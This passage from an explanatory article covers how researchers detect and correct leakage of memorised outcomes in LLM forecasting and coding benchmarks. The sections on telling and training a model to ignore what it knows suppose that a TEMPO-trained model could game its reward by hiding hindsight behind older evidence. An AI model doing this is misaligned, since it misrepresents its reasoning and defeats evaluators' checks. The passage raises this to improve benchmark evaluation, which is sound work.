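The estimate applies only near the cutoff, and it may be too low even there, because the training data contains few articles about events just before the cutoff and some outcomes are practically certain before they become official. To estimate leakage over the whole period, the evaluator has to extend the curve of honest errors backwards from the questions after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried this for a version of GPT-4o on programming problems. Depending on the shape of the curve and the period they fitted it to, the correction ranged from −17.5 to +10.2 percentage points, which is too wide a range to be useful.

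**A clean control model.** The evaluator can instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the model with a control that has memorised none of the answers. This assumes that, without leakage, both models' errors would change by the same amount between the two periods. The control may be worse overall, as long as it benefits equally from recency. Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.12 to 0.20, and the control's from 0.22 to 0.25. Recency then accounts for 0.03 of the tested model's 0.08 increase, and leakage for the other 0.05. Adding that 0.05 to the observed 0.12 gives an adjusted error of 0.17.

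If the control is too weak to make much use of recent knowledge, its score hardly changes over time, and the evaluator mistakes the better model's use of that knowledge for leakage. The evaluator can partly check whether the control is strong enough by comparing the two models on questions that neither could have memorised, but cannot check this on the older questions, where it matters most.

Zhang and Stadie also describe a method that asks each question in several wordings and tests whether the average forecast is correlated with its remaining error. The method can detect partial memory but cannot measure it. It also misses answers that the model knows perfectly, because those forecasts have no remaining error. On real questions, the results depended on how the researchers corrected for the model's overconfidence.

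### Twin models with planted leakage

To check these methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on about 95 million tokens of general text, mixed with invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's articles stated the real outcomes. The other copy was trained on the same articles with the outcomes removed, so it gained the same background knowledge but no answers. This is a small version of the two-run test for weights, since the copies differ only in what their training revealed about the future.

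The training text contained 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of each question's articles. The twin trained on the outcomes did no better than the other on questions without articles. Its advantage in Brier score was about 0.01 with one copy, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64.

The advantage was also much larger on hard questions, as the formula predicts. With 64 copies, it rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Zhang and Stadie estimated w from how far the forecasts had moved and used it to predict the inflation in each fifth for 16 and 64 copies. Seven of the ten predictions fell within the measured confidence intervals. The formula overestimated the inflation on the hardest questions, where memory moved the forecasts less.

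The jump method found the planted leak but overestimated its effect. At the cutoff, the date after which the articles gave no outcomes, the jump was 0.052 for the twin trained on them and a non-significant 0.012 for the other. The true inflation averaged 0.024 per question. One reason for the overestimate is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the trained twin became more likely to answer "no" to any question. This hurt its forecasts on later questions, where "yes" was more common, which enlarged the jump. A jump therefore measures the total effect of contamination around the cutoff, including any harm to later forecasts.

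The twins received relatively little extra training. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had trained from scratch on data containing known numbers of copies of benchmark questions and answers. Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and 256 copies by about 40. These were ordinary test questions, so the experiment confirms that memorisation inflates scores but cannot test whether the methods separate memorisation from recency.

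### Findings on leading models

Zhang and Stadie then applied the two methods to models whose training data they could not inspect. The first three rows of the table show results for forecasting questions, with effects measured in Brier score. The last row is for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with known dates.

| Models tested | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at its own cutoff | MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 | No significant jump |
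| Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3, before and after July 2025 | GPT-5 | No significant leakage |
| GPT-5.5 at its cutoff in December 2025 | Forecasts that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-Mini made before the outcomes | Jump of 0.078 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs | Models with later cutoffs | Jumps of 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points |

The first two rows do not prove that the models were free of leakage. Depending on the model, the tests could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.05 to 0.11. The test around July 2025 would also miss leakage that was equally strong before and after that date. The estimates also depended on the control. For Qwen3.5, the estimate was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, though neither was significant.

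GPT-5.5 appears in two rows with different results. MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 have cutoffs in January 2026, so they may have memorised the same outcomes, which would hide some of GPT-5.5's leakage. The archived forecasts are a better reference than these models because they were made before anyone knew the outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for the jump was 0.057 to 0.124, but only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff. The method also produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where no jump should occur. Overall, the results are fairly strong evidence of leakage near GPT-5.5's cutoff, but they don't show how much its scores on older questions are inflated.

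The results on programming problems show how the control can fail. When Zhang and Stadie extended the test to GPT-5, they got a significant estimate of −11.9 percentage points, which, taken literally, would mean that memorised solutions made GPT-5 worse. They attribute the result to the controls, which improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, contrary to the method's assumption.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

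The non-anticipativity constraint concerns only an agent's actions, so an agent that perfectly ignored its later knowledge would satisfy it. The easiest way to attempt this is to tell the model that its knowledge ends on a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. It worked on about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about a later fact, but on only 19.2% of questions where a later event indirectly affected the answer. For example, a model that is supposed to know nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020. If it answers 2021, it is using its knowledge of the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. Forecasting questions often depend on later events in this indirect way.

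Models trained to reason before answering did better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70% to 72% of them, and o3 on 48% to 53%. But success only meant that the model changed its answer when told to forget. With two options, a model could do this by choosing the one it remembers to be false, so its answer would still depend on the future.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their supposed cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On the indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. These rates depend heavily on the test. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the indirect questions in the earlier study and 57% in this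 one, which kept only questions that all its models could answer without a cutoff. Even the best prompt left about a third of GPT-4o's answers wrong, so a benchmark can't rely on such instructions.

### Training a model to ignore what it knows

In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour, to train two Qwen models to respect a date limit. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with a list of dated evidence, and a second language model checks the dates. If any answer in the group contains a claim from after the limit, each answer's reward is e^(−0.5n), where n is the number of such claims in that answer. An answer with no late claims gets 1, and an answer with one gets about 0.61. The model is rewarded for accuracy only when no answer in the group contains a late claim.

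Training with TEMPO reduced the share of leaked claims from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on stock rankings, basketball salaries and court cases. The method from *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, which checks claims and replaces leaked ones without retraining the model, left fewer leaked claims than TEMPO in five of the six combinations of model and task. TEMPO needs less computation after training, because the model makes only one attempt per question.

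Both results measure only what the model writes. TEMPO may even train a model to use hindsight without showing it. The model may have memorized the outcomes of TEMPO's training questions, and TEMPO rewards accurate answers as long as their stated evidence is old enough. A model could earn this reward by starting from the memorized outcome and finding earlier facts that support it.

The stock rankings give some reason to suspect hidden memory. They cover the start of the pandemic, which nobody could have predicted, yet the models trained with TEMPO scored 0.625 and 0.630, where random guessing gives 0.5. Without TEMPO, the same models scored 0.476 and 0.497 on rankings from after their training cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie take the difference as proof of genuine prediction, but it could also come from hidden memory. Testing the trained models on the later rankings would have helped to distinguish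 the two, but they did not do this.

### Models trained only on earlier text

A more reliable remedy is to train a model only on text from before decision time. In product form, this removes the future from the developer's information field, so the weights can't depend on it. Several research groups have built such models, including Time Machine GPT and DatedGPT. This remedy still requires the training text to be dated correctly.

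Such a model is useful for studying what someone could have predicted at the time, but its score does not measure how well a current commercial model would have done. Covering many dates is also expensive. A benchmark with a new decision time every month for five years would need either 60 versions of the model or a single version trained on data from before the first date, which would become more out of date as the replay went on.

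The stated cutoff of an ordinary model is a weaker guarantee. Developers may add newer material in later stages of training, and Kong and colleagues note that models sometimes give specific details of events after their stated cutoffs. They therefore ask researchers to report the latest date in the training data from all stages. For a model with public weights, the release date is a firmer limit, because a downloaded copy cannot contain information about later events. For Qwen3.5, whose developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, Zhang and Stadie treated questions as clean only if they resolved after the weights were released on 24 February.

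### Questions that resolve after the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie recommend using questions whose outcomes come after the cutoff whenever possible, because leakage through the weights is then zero and doesn't need to be estimated. For coding benchmarks, this means using bugs whose fixes appeared after the cutoff. A margin of a few weeks, like the 30 days in their experiment, protects against small errors in the stated cutoff date. If the outcomes are already public when the agent runs, its tools still need separate safeguards.

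Every new model makes some of these questions unusable, so builders have to keep adding more. Different training cutoffs also complicate comparisons between models. If one model's training data end in June and another's in December, the second has more recent information for forecasting events the following January. That advantage is legitimate, and a user who wants the best forecast may not care where it comes from. But a researcher who wants to know which model reasons better should give both the same recent evidence, or compare them on events equally far past their cutoffs.
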